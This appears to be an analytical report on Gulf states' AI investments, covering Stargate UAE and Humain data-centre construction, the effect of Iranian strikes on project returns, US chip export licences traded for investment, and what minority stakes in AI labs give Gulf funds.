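| Saudi site for xAI | Humain | xAI | 500 | Under construction in spring 2026 |
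| Riyadh and Dammam | Humain | Not disclosed | About 200 | Planned opening in mid-2026 |

Stargate UAE is the first gigawatt of the Abu Dhabi campus. G42's subsidiary Khazna is the developer, OpenAI and Oracle will operate the site, and Nvidia will supply the chips, according to Middle East AI News' *Tech leaders unite to build Stargate UAE AI hub*. G42 probably owns the chips and OpenAI will use them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*. If so, an Emirati company will pay most of the capital cost, and OpenAI will get computing power without buying the equipment.

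Some of that capacity will serve the UAE. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said the finished site could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to the most advanced AI models. OpenAI would presumably earn money from these customers, but the computing power used to serve them would not be available to train its next model.

In December 2025 Mubadala's chief executive, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, promised the first 200 megawatts by the third quarter of 2026, according to Kamel's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). By June the target had moved to the end of the year, TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported. Khazna announced in December that it had finished the two buildings, but it was only then starting to test the power, cooling and other systems before regular use, according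 to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*.

Epoch AI projects that Stargate UAE will reach 1,000 megawatts in early 2028, at a capital cost of about $37.9 billion including chips. It would then have as much computing power as two million of Nvidia's older H100 chips. The first 200 megawatts account for $7.6 billion of the cost. If equity covered 25 per cent of the total, the owners would put in about $9.5 billion and lenders $28.4 billion, although G42 may use a different mix of equity and debt.

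The date looks optimistic. Epoch AI's latest satellite image is from November 2025, and its fastest scenario assumed that work on eight more buildings would start the following month. According to Telecompaper, Khazna was only beginning to mobilise for the next phase in December 2026. The first two buildings took about 18 months from land clearing to completion. If the other eight are starting now and take as long, they will not be ready before mid-2028. G42 said in October 2025 that it expected to complete the site in three years, or by late 2028.

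The remaining 4 gigawatts are much less certain. G42 was in advanced talks with Google, Microsoft and several chip companies about joining the campus, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025), but the war has since led officials to reconsider where to build.

### Humain's data centres in Saudi Arabia

Besides buying shares in xAI, Humain is helping the lab expand its computing power through a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia, which xAI announced in 2025. Latitude Media reported that the site was still under construction in spring 2026.

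Humain's first two sites, in Riyadh and Dammam, were to open in the second quarter of 2026 with about 100 megawatts each, according to Informa Connect, which cites an August 2025 CNBC report. Humain has received at least some advanced Nvidia chips, and some Saudi government services reportedly use them. But Humain's executives gave few specifics about their plans on a Saudi podcast in May 2026, according to Just Security.

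Humain wants more than 6 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in Saudi Arabia. In September 2026 it planned to raise an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors for data centres, according to the Saudi business newspaper Al Eqtisadiah (2026). If Humain used all of that as equity and borrowed three times as much, it could build a $10 billion site. At Epoch AI's cost per megawatt for Stargate UAE, $10 billion would buy about 260 megawatts, or 4 per cent of the plan. The full 6 gigawatts would cost roughly $227 billion at the same rate.

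Saudi Arabia has won support from Goldman Sachs and other large financial firms, according to AGSI, so PIF would not have to supply all the money. American companies are also investing there, including Amazon, which has committed $5.3 billion to an AI centre in Riyadh, according to CSIS. This outside money helps Humain build more, but it also means that American companies, rather than oil wealth, fund part of the Gulf's new capacity.

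### The Iranian strikes

In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged three Amazon Web Services data centres, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Latitude Media describes these as the first confirmed military strikes on a major cloud provider. Just Security reports that Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centres in Bahrain again in July, after a ceasefire collapsed. Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted in September.

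Iran also threatened Stargate UAE. Its armed forces released a video in April showing a map of the project's supposed location, and two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base. The base hosts American troops, and Iran targeted it during the war.

The UAE is revising its data centre plans, six people told Reuters (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). The country will probably build a network of data centres in several places instead of one 26-square-kilometre campus. Officials are considering underground buildings and want to include missile and drone defences. The first gigawatt of capacity would stay where it is, with extra protection. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviewed the details.

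Analysts disagree about how much the strikes matter. Soliman (2026), writing for the Middle East Institute, argues that Iran failed to change the fundamentals of the Gulf's AI plans. Two buildings at Stargate UAE were completed during the war, which supports his argument, and The Washington Post's *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war* also found the richest Gulf states pressing ahead. But governments can continue a project for reasons of their own, while a cloud company choosing a site for its next data centre has to consider months of lost service and can build elsewhere.

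### What the war does to returns

Phillips-Robins and colleagues used a financial model to compare a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries. They estimate that before the war a developer in the UAE needed about 22 months from approval to first operation, two months less than in the United States. The UAE site would have been worth 3.5 per cent more over its lifetime than the American one, largely because it could start earning sooner.

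They then assumed a short war that delays the site by six months, raises construction costs, excluding computing equipment, by 10 per cent and adds a yearly insurance premium of 0.5 per cent of the capital cost. Under these assumptions, the Emirati site was worth 1.7 per cent less than the American one, a fall of about 5 percentage points. Just Security applies these results to the Gulf's current plans, and two of its authors also worked on the model.

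Most of the loss comes from the delay. A site of this size earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, and investors value money less the later it arrives. In the American version of the model, a six-month delay cost $353 million of a roughly $10 billion lifetime value. A loss of that size alone would erase the UAE's lead.

The other two costs can be estimated from Epoch AI's figures, which imply a capital cost of about $3.8 billion for 100 megawatts. Buildings, power and cooling make up roughly $1 billion, so a 10 per cent increase in their cost adds about $100 million, or 1 per cent of the site's lifetime value. Annual insurance at 0.5 per cent of the capital cost is $19 million, or about $230 million over the model's 12 years. Discounted to today's money, these payments reduce the site's value by 1 to 2 per cent.

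In a longer war, with a one-year delay, 20 per cent higher construction costs and a 1 per cent premium, the Emirati site was worth 7.8 per cent less than the American one. The UAE then ranked sixth of the ten countries.

Insurance could cost far more than in either scenario. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that $100 million of war cover in the Gulf cost $5 million after fighting began, 19 times the earlier price. At that rate, a premium of 0.5 per cent of the capital cost would insure only a tenth of the site. The price may have fallen since, but lenders would probably insist on more than a tenth, because a missile could destroy the building that secures their loan.

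The UAE's speed before the war is also uncertain. The 22-month estimate draws partly on announced schedules, and GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* noted that no one had yet built a data centre of 100 megawatts or more there. Khazna was about to deliver its 100-megawatt site in Ajman in December 2026, according to Nagraj (2026) in *UAE–US AI Campus*, and Epoch AI reports that the project ran more than a year late. GovAI found that total costs in the two countries were similar when it left out differences in connection times, so if the UAE is not reliably faster, it may have had little financial advantage even in peacetime.

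Delays cost owners more when they have borrowed. In the model, a large technology company pays for the site from its own cash. A project company, however, has to pay interest while it waits for rent. On the $15 billion loan in the earlier example, six extra months of interest at 7 per cent would cost $525 million, more than a tenth of the owners' equity. The actual cost would probably be lower, because developers usually install the chips last and need not borrow for them until then.

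A gap of 1.7 per cent amounts to about $170 million on a 100-megawatt site. An Emirati government that wants data centres in its own country could easily accept that. Investors who care only about returns would have a reason to build in the United States instead, and a longer war would strengthen that reason.

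## Chip export licences in exchange for investment

A Gulf government can build a data centre at home even if the returns are poor, but it can't fill it with advanced AI chips without US permission. The Trump administration has granted that permission in stages since May 2025, while Gulf governments have promised to invest in the United States. Neither side has published a ratio of dollars invested to chips licensed, and some of the best-known figures come from drafts.

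### Why Gulf buyers need American permission

An *export licence* is permission from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to ship controlled goods to a foreign buyer. According to the law firm Covington, the rules cover advanced chips made anywhere in the world if they have a qualifying link to the United States. Nvidia, which relies on factories in Taiwan, may therefore need a licence to sell chips to Abu Dhabi even if they never pass through the United States.

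BIS sorts countries into groups, and exporters check the buyer's group to see what needs a licence. Until July 2026 the UAE was in group D:4, for countries that raise concerns about missile technology. Exporters needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to a D:4 country unless it also belonged to a more trusted group. Sales to Saudi Arabia needed approval too.

American officials worried mainly that the chips would end up serving China. Smugglers could ship them there, or Chinese companies could rent them over the internet. A source told Reuters in early 2025 that organised smugglers were sending AI chips to China from several countries, including the UAE, according to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. China is also the UAE's largest trading partner, and Huawei and Alibaba Cloud both operate in the UAE.

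G42, the Abu Dhabi AI company, had begun to cut its Chinese ties before Trump returned to office. It promised to divest from Huawei, which cleared the way for Microsoft to invest $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, according to Hawkins in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*. The CIA had sent a veteran officer to Abu Dhabi in 2023 to judge whether G42 could handle American technology safely. He eventually helped the Emiratis address Washington's concerns, The Jerusalem Post reported, citing The Wall Street Journal.

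In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It extended the licence requirement for the most powerful chips to the whole world and put the Gulf states in a middle tier of countries that could import only limited numbers of them. The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would scrap the rule, and told officials not to enforce it. Gulf buyers gained little at first, because the older controls on D:4 countries still applied.

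### The May 2025 agreement and its missing quota

Trump was touring the Gulf that week, and negotiators were working on a much larger deal. Freifeld reported in *US close to letting UAE import millions of Nvidia AI chips* that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year until at least 2027. G42 would get 100,000 of them a year, and the rest would go to American companies, such as Microsoft and Oracle, that might build data centres in the UAE.

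Just Security estimates that 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips would fill a 100-megawatt data centre. At that rate, the annual quota of 500,000 chips would have filled about 1,400 megawatts of data-centre capacity, enough for the UAE to equip the 5-gigawatt campus planned for Abu Dhabi in three and a half years. G42's share would have filled nearly 300 megawatts a year.

The two governments announced their agreement on 15 May without mentioning a quota. The Commerce Department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* describes the campus, a working group to monitor progress and a promise to make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in the United States. Freifeld's sources had warned that the terms could change and that opposition inside the US government was growing. The 500,000 figure is therefore best treated as a draft term, although many later accounts present it as agreed.

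American companies were also to be the main users of the campus. According to the Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the two governments reserved its computing power for large American cloud companies and other approved cloud providers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said American companies would operate the data centres. The UAE would so host and partly own a great deal of computing power without controlling who used most of it.

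### The matching commitment

In return, the UAE made a *matching commitment* to "invest in, build, or finance" data centres in the United States that are "at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025).

The draft Freifeld described was stricter: it would have required G42 itself to build a similar facility in the United States for every one it built in the UAE. Under the published wording, any Emirati investor can meet the commitment, including by lending money or buying part of an existing company.

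If buying existing data centres counts, the UAE may already have met much of its matching commitment. Aligned Data Centers, which MGX and its partners bought in July 2026, has more working and planned capacity than the Abu Dhabi campus, though most of the money went to its previous owners. The White House did not say how it would count a site with several owners, whether the money had to pay for new construction, or what would happen if the UAE fell short.

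Epoch AI's estimate for Stargate UAE implies that building a full 5-gigawatt match from scratch would cost roughly $190 billion, including chips. Lenders and tenants could supply much of that. The UAE would also owe less if it built less at home, so the war with Iran may reduce the commitment by slowing construction in Abu Dhabi.

*US opens advanced chip gateway to G42* (The Star, November 2025) quoted a promise that what was built in the UAE would be "fully mirrored in the United States". The speaker then talked about identical performance and trust at every location, and gave no amount of money.

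The matching commitment is part of a broader Emirati pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. That would require $140 billion a year from the UAE alone, slightly more than all the Gulf funds together expected to invest worldwide in 2026. The pledge covers energy, manufacturing and other industries as well as data centres.

### The first licences

BIS approved American companies before G42, which was still waiting for approval in November 2025. Hawkins reported that BIS had by then allowed Microsoft and Oracle to use advanced chips in Emirati projects, although Microsoft's president said the company had to meet "very strict conditions".

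On 19 November the Commerce Department approved chip sales to G42 and to Humain, the Saudi AI company. According to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, both companies could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, then Nvidia's most advanced chips, but it was unclear whether the limit applied to each company or to the two combined. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Hawkins and Pietsch, 2025) reports that it was 35,000 each. Just Security describes the approvals as enough for a 100-megawatt data centre in each country.

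Both companies had wanted far more. G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year, and Humain had talked of 600,000 over three years. Still, Epoch AI's cost figures for Stargate UAE imply that equipping 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity takes about $2.8 billion of chips and other computing hardware, so each approval was valuable to Nvidia and its suppliers.

The approvals also came with security and reporting requirements. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department reportedly approved the sales only after pressing the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges. This is the most direct evidence that officials used the licences to obtain investment rather than simply announcing the two together.

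The chips took even longer to arrive. According to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, the Emirati ambassador to Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, confirmed in May 2026 that the first batch of advanced Nvidia chips had reached the UAE, but did not say how many. A year after negotiators discussed 500,000 chips a year, G42 had permission for 35,000 and had received some of them.

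The Commerce Department also considered a similar exchange worldwide. A draft rule of March 2026 would have required foreign buyers of 200,000 or more chips to invest in American data centres. Humain's plans for 600,000 chips were well above that threshold, though G42's November approval was far below it. The department withdrew the draft. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the administration no longer intended to replace the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). No general rule now links chips to investment, so each government has to negotiate its own terms.

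### What the July 2026 rule allows

Under a new rule, BIS moved the UAE from groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5, which includes close American allies, on 10 July 2026 (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). Exporters can send many more kinds of sensitive goods to A:5 countries without applying for a licence each time.

The move would normally have freed every buyer in the UAE from chip licences, because BIS enforces its country-wide chip controls only against certain D-group countries. But BIS kept the licence requirement for the UAE and exempted a list of approved buyers. Covington explains that BIS relied on the text of the AI Diffusion Rule to do this for the most powerful chips. The Trump administration had stopped enforcing that rule but never formally repealed it.

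The table shows who can receive advanced chips in the UAE. The third column refers to *Strategic Trade Authorization*, a standing permission for other sensitive goods, including some military equipment.

| Buyer in the UAE | Advanced AI chips | Strategic Trade Authorization | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence needed | Yes | None |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No licence needed | No | 6 April 2027 |
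| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No licence needed | Yes | None |
| MGX | Licence needed, with a favourable review | No | – |
| Other companies | Licence needed unless BIS adds them to the list | Only if BIS approves them | – |

An exporter can ship without a licence only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list. G42 therefore cannot import chips without a licence and pass them on to an unlisted company. The government's approval does not cover state-owned companies, contractors or organisations that receive government grants, so Abu Dhabi cannot avoid the licence by ordering chips through a ministry for one of its businesses.

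Other companies can ask to join the list. The commerce secretary must decide within 30 days, in consultation with the secretary of state and the national security adviser. Anthropic is not on the list although MGX owns shares in it, so a stake held by Abu Dhabi evidently does not bring a lab automatic approval.

BIS wrote that it intends to "favorably review" licence applications involving MGX for chips and servers bound for the UAE, but it did not exempt MGX itself from licensing. Morgan Lewis points out that this statement appears only in the introduction to the rule, not in the regulation, so exporters still have to apply for each transaction. Favourable review could help MGX supply data centres in which it invests, but BIS can still refuse applications.

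### The deadline for G42

G42 and Core42 can buy chips without a licence for only 270 days. BIS wrote in its introduction that they must "become U.S. companies", a phrase it did not define, by 6 April 2027 or apply again to stay on the list.

G42 could meet this condition by registering a parent company in the United States while Abu Dhabi kept all the shares, by moving its headquarters there, or by selling a majority of its shares to Americans. In *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE*, the law firm Morrison Foerster interprets the phrase to mean moving the headquarters. Just Security reports that Emirati officials have promised that American investors will own most of the company.

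G42 executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*, citing Bloomberg. Abu Dhabi could reinvest the proceeds in the labs or in data centres, but it would lose majority ownership of the company at the centre of its AI plans. If Washington wants more control in return for chips, those chips will do less to help the UAE build its own AI industry.

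The authorisation expires on 6 April unless BIS gives notice otherwise, and the regulation contains no exception for a company that meets the condition of becoming American. Even if G42 does so, it will probably still need BIS to act before that date.

### How free the access is

Just Security describes the rule as giving the Emirati government and G42 "near-unfettered access" to the most advanced American AI technology. That description is fair on quantity, since the 2025 draft would have limited G42 to 100,000 chips a year and BIS now sets no limit on what G42 can buy before April.

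Buildings and electricity are now the tighter constraint. The first two buildings at Stargate UAE have a planned capacity of 200 megawatts, enough for about 70,000 Blackwell chips by Just Security's ratio. G42 could buy more chips and store them while it finishes other sites, since the rule does not require it to return chips when its authorisation ends. But chips lose value quickly as newer ones appear, so a large stockpile would be expensive.

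US export controls on advanced chips still apply to most of the UAE. An Emirati bank or university that wants its own chips needs a licence or a place on the list of named recipients. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs writes in *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* that press reports overstated the change, because BIS widened the exceptions for named recipients and left the underlying controls in place.

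Some controls also apply to the approved buyers. An exporter still needs a licence to supply a company headquartered in China, wherever that company operates. It also needs one if it knows that someone will use the chips to train a model for Chinese military intelligence or for weapons of mass destruction.

The arrangement is easy to reverse. Export-control law allowed BIS to issue the rule without asking for public comment, and a later administration could presumably withdraw it the same way. The Next Web concludes that the UAE has received only temporary permission in return for each concession. G42's permission is temporary, but the approval for Emirati government agencies has no expiry date.

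### The case for the bargain

Supporters of the bargain first point to the UAE's investment. In the July rule, BIS valued the UAE's foreign direct investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion, but the White House had put it at $35 billion in 2023. Direct investment normally means a substantial stake in a business, so the larger figure probably includes other assets, such as small shareholdings and bonds, or money that the UAE has only promised.

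Chip licences cannot explain all of the investment the Emiratis have actually made. MGX first bought OpenAI shares in October 2024, seven months before the agreement and while Joe Biden was still president. It might have done so partly to win favour in Washington, but the US had not offered chips in return. MGX's motives for later purchases are harder to judge, because its stakes in the labs were profitable and the Emirati government also wanted licences.

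Sales are a more certain gain. Epoch AI's figures imply that the hardware for 500,000 chips a year would cost about $40 billion. By comparison, all US goods exports to the UAE in 2025 were worth $31.4 billion, according to the UAE Embassy. Chips shipped directly from Taiwan might not count as American exports, but Nvidia would still earn the profit.

Others see a chance to tie the region to American technology. Soliman (2026) argues in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* that the security standards in the November approvals give emerging markets a reason to choose American technology over Chinese alternatives. The administration has similarly argued that blanket restrictions push friendly countries towards Chinese suppliers. Humain has publicly promised not to buy Huawei equipment, and Ambassador Al Otaiba says the UAE is "all in on American tech".

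The Gulf states have also kept ties with other countries. MGX is working with Mistral in France, and the Saudi oil company Aramco has invested in a French quantum computing firm. Soliman told Reuters in 2025 that the UAE could deepen its technology partnership with America while preserving its trade with China. The bargain has probably tied the Gulf's most advanced computing more closely to the United States, but it has not ended the Gulf's wider relationship with China.

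### The case against it

Critics worry most about Chinese companies renting the chips. When BIS granted individual licences, it could require the buyer to limit remote access. Just Security argues that those limits lapsed when approved buyers stopped needing licences. The remaining controls focus on Chinese ownership of the chips and on military uses, so a Chinese company that rented computing power in Abu Dhabi to train a commercial model might not breach them.

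G42 is testing its own safeguard, a system that uses cryptography to track the work running on its chips and lets American officials check it in real time. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, praised the system and called it voluntary. After the July rule, G42 said it remained committed to rigorous safeguards. The system could detect misuse faster than periodic reports, but G42 would have less obligation to keep it running than if a licence required it.

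Another concern is the theft of *model weights*, the files of numbers that a lab produces by training a model. A thief can run the model without paying to train it. If OpenAI runs its best models in Abu Dhabi, it has to protect the weights there. The US government has less authority there than at home and, under the new rule, less information about the sites.

New Lines Institute's *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation* proposes two tiers of penalties, depending on how often and when chips were diverted. This might deter smuggling without stopping all sales, but only if officials could find out where the chips had gone.

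The United States may also have given up leverage. When every shipment needs a licence, officials can ask for something in return each time, as they reportedly did with the UAE's investment pledges in 2025. Just Security argues that the administration gave up this power in July and got little for it. The UAE seems to have made no new security commitments and no visible concessions on its relations with China or Russia.

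The April deadline weakens that argument for G42, because Washington can demand American ownership, more investment or better monitoring before it renews the authorisation. No such deadline applies to the Emirati government. The administration may also have been rewarding the UAE for earlier help. BIS wrote that the UAE had played a key role in advancing American interests during the war with Iran, and *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) also links the rule to the UAE's growing part in Washington's strategy there.

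### The stake in the Trump family's crypto company

Four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Emirati officials and entities invested half a billion dollars in World Liberty Financial, his family's cryptocurrency company. They received a stake of almost half the company, according to Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale*. Just Security identifies the buyer as Sheikh Tahnoon, the UAE's national security adviser, who also chairs G42 and MGX. The family of Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy, helped found World Liberty Financial.

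MGX later used World Liberty's *stablecoin*, a digital token designed to stay worth one dollar, to pay for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). The issuer of a stablecoin usually holds a dollar in safe assets for every token and keeps the interest. If the reserves earned 4 per cent, $2 billion of tokens would bring in $80 million a year for as long as their owners kept them.

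Critics infer that the Emiratis bought influence over chip policy. The Senate Democrats count at least ten actions the Trump administration has taken since the investment that benefited the UAE. Senator Elizabeth Warren condemned the July rule and called for Lutnick to testify about it. When asked about the family's businesses, the White House usually answers that Trump's children manage his assets in a trust and that he has no conflict of interest.

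The sequence of events fits the critics' account but does not prove it. Sheikh Tahnoon had a financial tie to the president's family while his companies sought licences from the president's administration, which is a serious conflict of interest whether or not anyone made a deal. But Humain, which took no part in the World Liberty purchase, got the same number of chips as G42 in November 2025. The July rule is harder to explain as general policy because only the UAE benefited, though the UAE's support for the United States in the war could also explain it.

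The dispute could also affect chip exports. Just Security expected political scrutiny of the chip deals to intensify if control of Congress changed in the November 2026 elections. The new Congress sits from January 2027, three months before G42's authorisation expires. It could hold hearings on the rule while BIS decides whether to renew the authorisation.

### Saudi Arabia's and Qatar's terms

Saudi Arabia promised to invest $600 billion in the United States when Trump visited in May 2025. Its announcement included plans to buy large quantities of chips from Nvidia and two other American companies. The pledge equals about two-thirds of PIF's assets, most of which are invested at home. The kingdom has not announced a commitment to match its own data centres with American ones.

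Humain's 35,000 chips put it level with G42 for eight months, but it has been well behind since July because it still needs licences and G42 does not. The exemption for American companies on the UAE list does not apply in Saudi Arabia, so a lab that wants chips in the Gulf quickly has a reason to choose Abu Dhabi. Just Security expects Saudi Arabia, Israel and other Gulf states to ask for similar treatment, and Morgan Lewis expects BIS to use the Emirati rule as a template.

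The White House put its deals with Qatar at $1.2 trillion, twice the Saudi pledge and more than twice QIA's total assets. Yet the November approvals went only to Emirati and Saudi companies, and the July rule did not benefit Qatar. QIA still bought shares in Anthropic and xAI, so a Gulf fund will evidently invest in the labs without a chip deal like the UAE's. QIA may have expected a good return or hoped to gain something else.

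## What the Gulf governments want and how much control they get

Whether a Gulf government would accept a lower return from the labs depends on what else it wants from them. The governments rarely rank their aims in public, so their actions are usually a better guide than their statements.

### Financial return

ADIA and QIA say they invest on purely economic grounds, while MGX tends to talk about technology. The National (2026) reports that when MGX joined Anthropic's May 2026 round, it said it was excited to support the lab's safety research, computing capacity and product growth. An investor that hopes to keep buying shares has good reason to praise the company, so the statement is weak evidence of MGX's motives.

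MGX's purchases are better evidence of its aims. It owns shares in three labs that compete for the same customers, chips and researchers. EnterpriseAM points out that people often see backing one lab as taking sides, which MGX has avoided by backing all three. This is what an investor would do if it expected AI to be valuable but could not tell which lab would win. An investor seeking control of one lab would concentrate its money there instead of helping to finance its competitors.

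Gulf funds would have struggled to afford control anyway. MGX's entire $49 billion fund would have bought less than 4 per cent of Anthropic at the company's value after its first day of trading. Even ADIA, with about $1.1 trillion, could not have bought the whole company at that price.

MGX also has an unrealised gain of about $20 billion on its Anthropic shares. That is enough to explain why it kept buying, even if Abu Dhabi also had other aims, so its purchases are weak evidence of what it would do if a tax made the expected return mediocre.

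### Income after oil

Gulf governments can invest oil revenue in a different industry by buying shares in AI labs, but these shares are a small part of Abu Dhabi's savings. ADIA, Mubadala and L'imad together hold about $1.8 trillion. A $20 billion gain is about 1 per cent of that, and some of the gain belongs to MGX's outside investors.

Saudi Arabia wants much of its future income to come from its domestic economy. PIF's strategy for 2026 to 2030 includes a group of investments meant to "drive the growth of the local economy", according to AGSI. PIF was already reconsidering expensive projects such as Neom, a planned city in the desert, before the war with Iran. A Saudi purchase of shares in American AI labs therefore competes for money with Saudi factories, ports and housing.

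The war has increased the demands on Abu Dhabi's money too. L'imad plans to invest billions in port infrastructure outside the Strait of Hormuz, which would help the UAE keep exporting if Iran closed the strait again. ADIA, the Gulf's largest fund, could not easily make a similar change because it has virtually no domestic assets. It therefore remains an investor abroad, but its holdings are too broad to make it an obvious candidate to rescue AI labs.

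### Computing power at home

Gulf governments hoped the 2025 deals would make the region the "third epicenter" of AI after the United States and China, a phrase Just Security attributes to a Saudi-based executive. With enough advanced chips, G42 and Humain could train their own frontier models. The campuses under construction and the very large chip orders both companies sought fit this aim.

The governments have since become more cautious in public. The UAE's AI minister said the country was expanding its data centres in a measured way and not building them "blindly" ahead of demand. Even before the war, Saudi officials had begun to stress using existing models over training new ones. Recent deals follow the same pattern, with G42 working with the Spanish bank Santander on banking tools and Aramco working with IBM on industrial uses of AI.

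Buying shares in AI labs can help a Gulf government negotiate for chips, though it does not in itself bring any to the Gulf. Some people in Washington would welcome an exchange of investment for chips. The New Lines Institute argued in January 2026 that American technology companies could not easily pay for all the planned data centres themselves, and that the US government should ease chip restrictions partly to secure Emirati finance.

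But a government gains less from further investment once it has the chips. The Emirati government and G42 no longer need licences, although G42 has a reason to please Washington until it renews its permission in April 2027. Buying shares after that would probably do little for Emirati chip supplies unless the rules changed again.

### American protection

According to Just Security, the scale of the Gulf's commitments led observers to suspect that the governments wanted to secure American military support for a time when their oil mattered less. If American companies had valuable data centres in Abu Dhabi, the United States would lose more by leaving the city undefended. Gulf-owned shares in a San Francisco lab would give it less reason to defend the Gulf, because an attack on the region would not damage the lab.

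During the war, Iran made American-owned data centres in the UAE and Bahrain some of its first targets, so the buildings attracted attacks instead of deterring them. Just Security adds that the Gulf states are suffering the consequences of a war that the United States chose to start. Washington later relaxed its chip rules for the UAE but gave the country no new promise of defence in exchange.

Qatar obtained a stronger security promise without a comparable AI deal. After Israel bombed Doha in September 2025, President Trump signed an executive order under which the United States would treat an armed attack on Qatar as a threat to its own security. Qatar hosts the largest American military base in the Middle East and mediates in conflicts that matter to Washington. Its small holdings in Anthropic and xAI are unlikely to have been as important.

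Gulf governments also look beyond the United States for investments and technology. China and the United Kingdom received the most Gulf investment after the United States in the first half of 2026 (Belbagi, 2026, *Where will Gulf sovereign wealth funds focus their security investments?*). Just Security interprets MGX's growing commitment to its French venture with Mistral, and Aramco's investment in the quantum computing firm Pasqal, as signs of a wish for technology from outside the United States and China.

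The French venture only partly frees Abu Dhabi from American control. Nvidia is a partner, so the site will probably depend on American chips. But the venture does give Abu Dhabi a link to a lab outside the United States and computing power in a country that Iran is much less likely to attack.

### Skills and local industry

The UAE relies heavily on foreigners to build and run its AI industry. Just Security cites an estimate that only about 15 per cent of the country's AI workers were educated there, compared with more than half in Saudi Arabia and nearly 70 per cent in the United States. To train more people, the UAE founded a specialist AI university in Abu Dhabi in 2019, whose first students started in 2021. The war will make it harder to attract and keep staff from abroad.

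Minority shareholders have no right to a lab's engineers or trade secrets, so financial stakes do little to fill this gap. A joint project can do more. Engineers in Abu Dhabi may learn a good deal from helping OpenAI and Oracle run Stargate UAE, even if they never see how OpenAI trains its models.

The promise to make G42 mostly American-owned is an odd step for a government that wants a national industry. Emirati officials may have decided that G42 would do more for the local economy with American owners and plenty of chips than under Emirati ownership without the chips.

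### Influence over AI

In 2017 the UAE adopted a strategy to become a world leader in AI by 2031. Its rulers want other governments to consult them about AI as well as sell it to them. Just Security expects the July chip rule to increase Emirati influence over American AI policy, because so much computing power may end up in the UAE.

Investment also gives MGX access to the people who run the labs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met MGX's chief executive, Ahmed Yahia Al Idrissi, during a tour of the Middle East in October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Held Funding Talks With MGX During Mideast Tour* (2025). Such a meeting lets an investor make its views known but does not oblige the lab to act on them.

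### How Abu Dhabi, Riyadh and Doha differ

The three governments have built very different relationships with American AI.

| Government | Shares in labs | Data centre at home for a lab | Advanced American chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi | OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI | OpenAI | No licence needed for government agencies or, until April 2027, G42 |
| Saudi Arabia | xAI | xAI | Licence needed; up to 35,000 approved for Humain |
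| Qatar | Anthropic, xAI | None known | Licence needed; no approval like Humain's |

Of the Gulf governments, Abu Dhabi has linked its investments most closely to its foreign policy. It created MGX specifically for AI and put the national security adviser in charge. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) describes the UAE as the Gulf state with the greatest exposure to the AI race through private companies. The UAE also has the most reasons to keep buying if returns fall.

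Saudi Arabia's investment is closer to a customer relationship. Humain owns part of xAI and is also building a data centre for it, so the Saudis gain a tenant and some local industry. PIF's domestic obligations limit how often the kingdom can make such deals.

Qatar resembles an ordinary investor more than the other two do. QIA bought its shares with no known promise of chips or data centres in return. But it set up its own AI company, Qai, in December 2025, so this may change. For now, lower returns would probably discourage Qatar sooner than Abu Dhabi.

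### What a minority shareholder can do

Shareholders elect a company's directors, who appoint the chief executive and approve the largest decisions. Normally each share has one vote, so an investor with 2 per cent can affect the result only when the other shareholders are closely divided. Many technology companies give their founders shares with extra votes.

An investor can negotiate for a seat on the board, which matters more than the votes that come with a small stake. A director sees confidential plans and can question managers before they act, but must serve the company's interests rather than those of the investor who nominated them. Some investors settle for an *observer*, who attends meetings and reads the board papers but can't vote.

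*Information rights* entitle an investor in a private company to regular financial accounts, and sometimes to budgets or visits. They normally end when the company lists on a stock exchange, because it must then publish its accounts.

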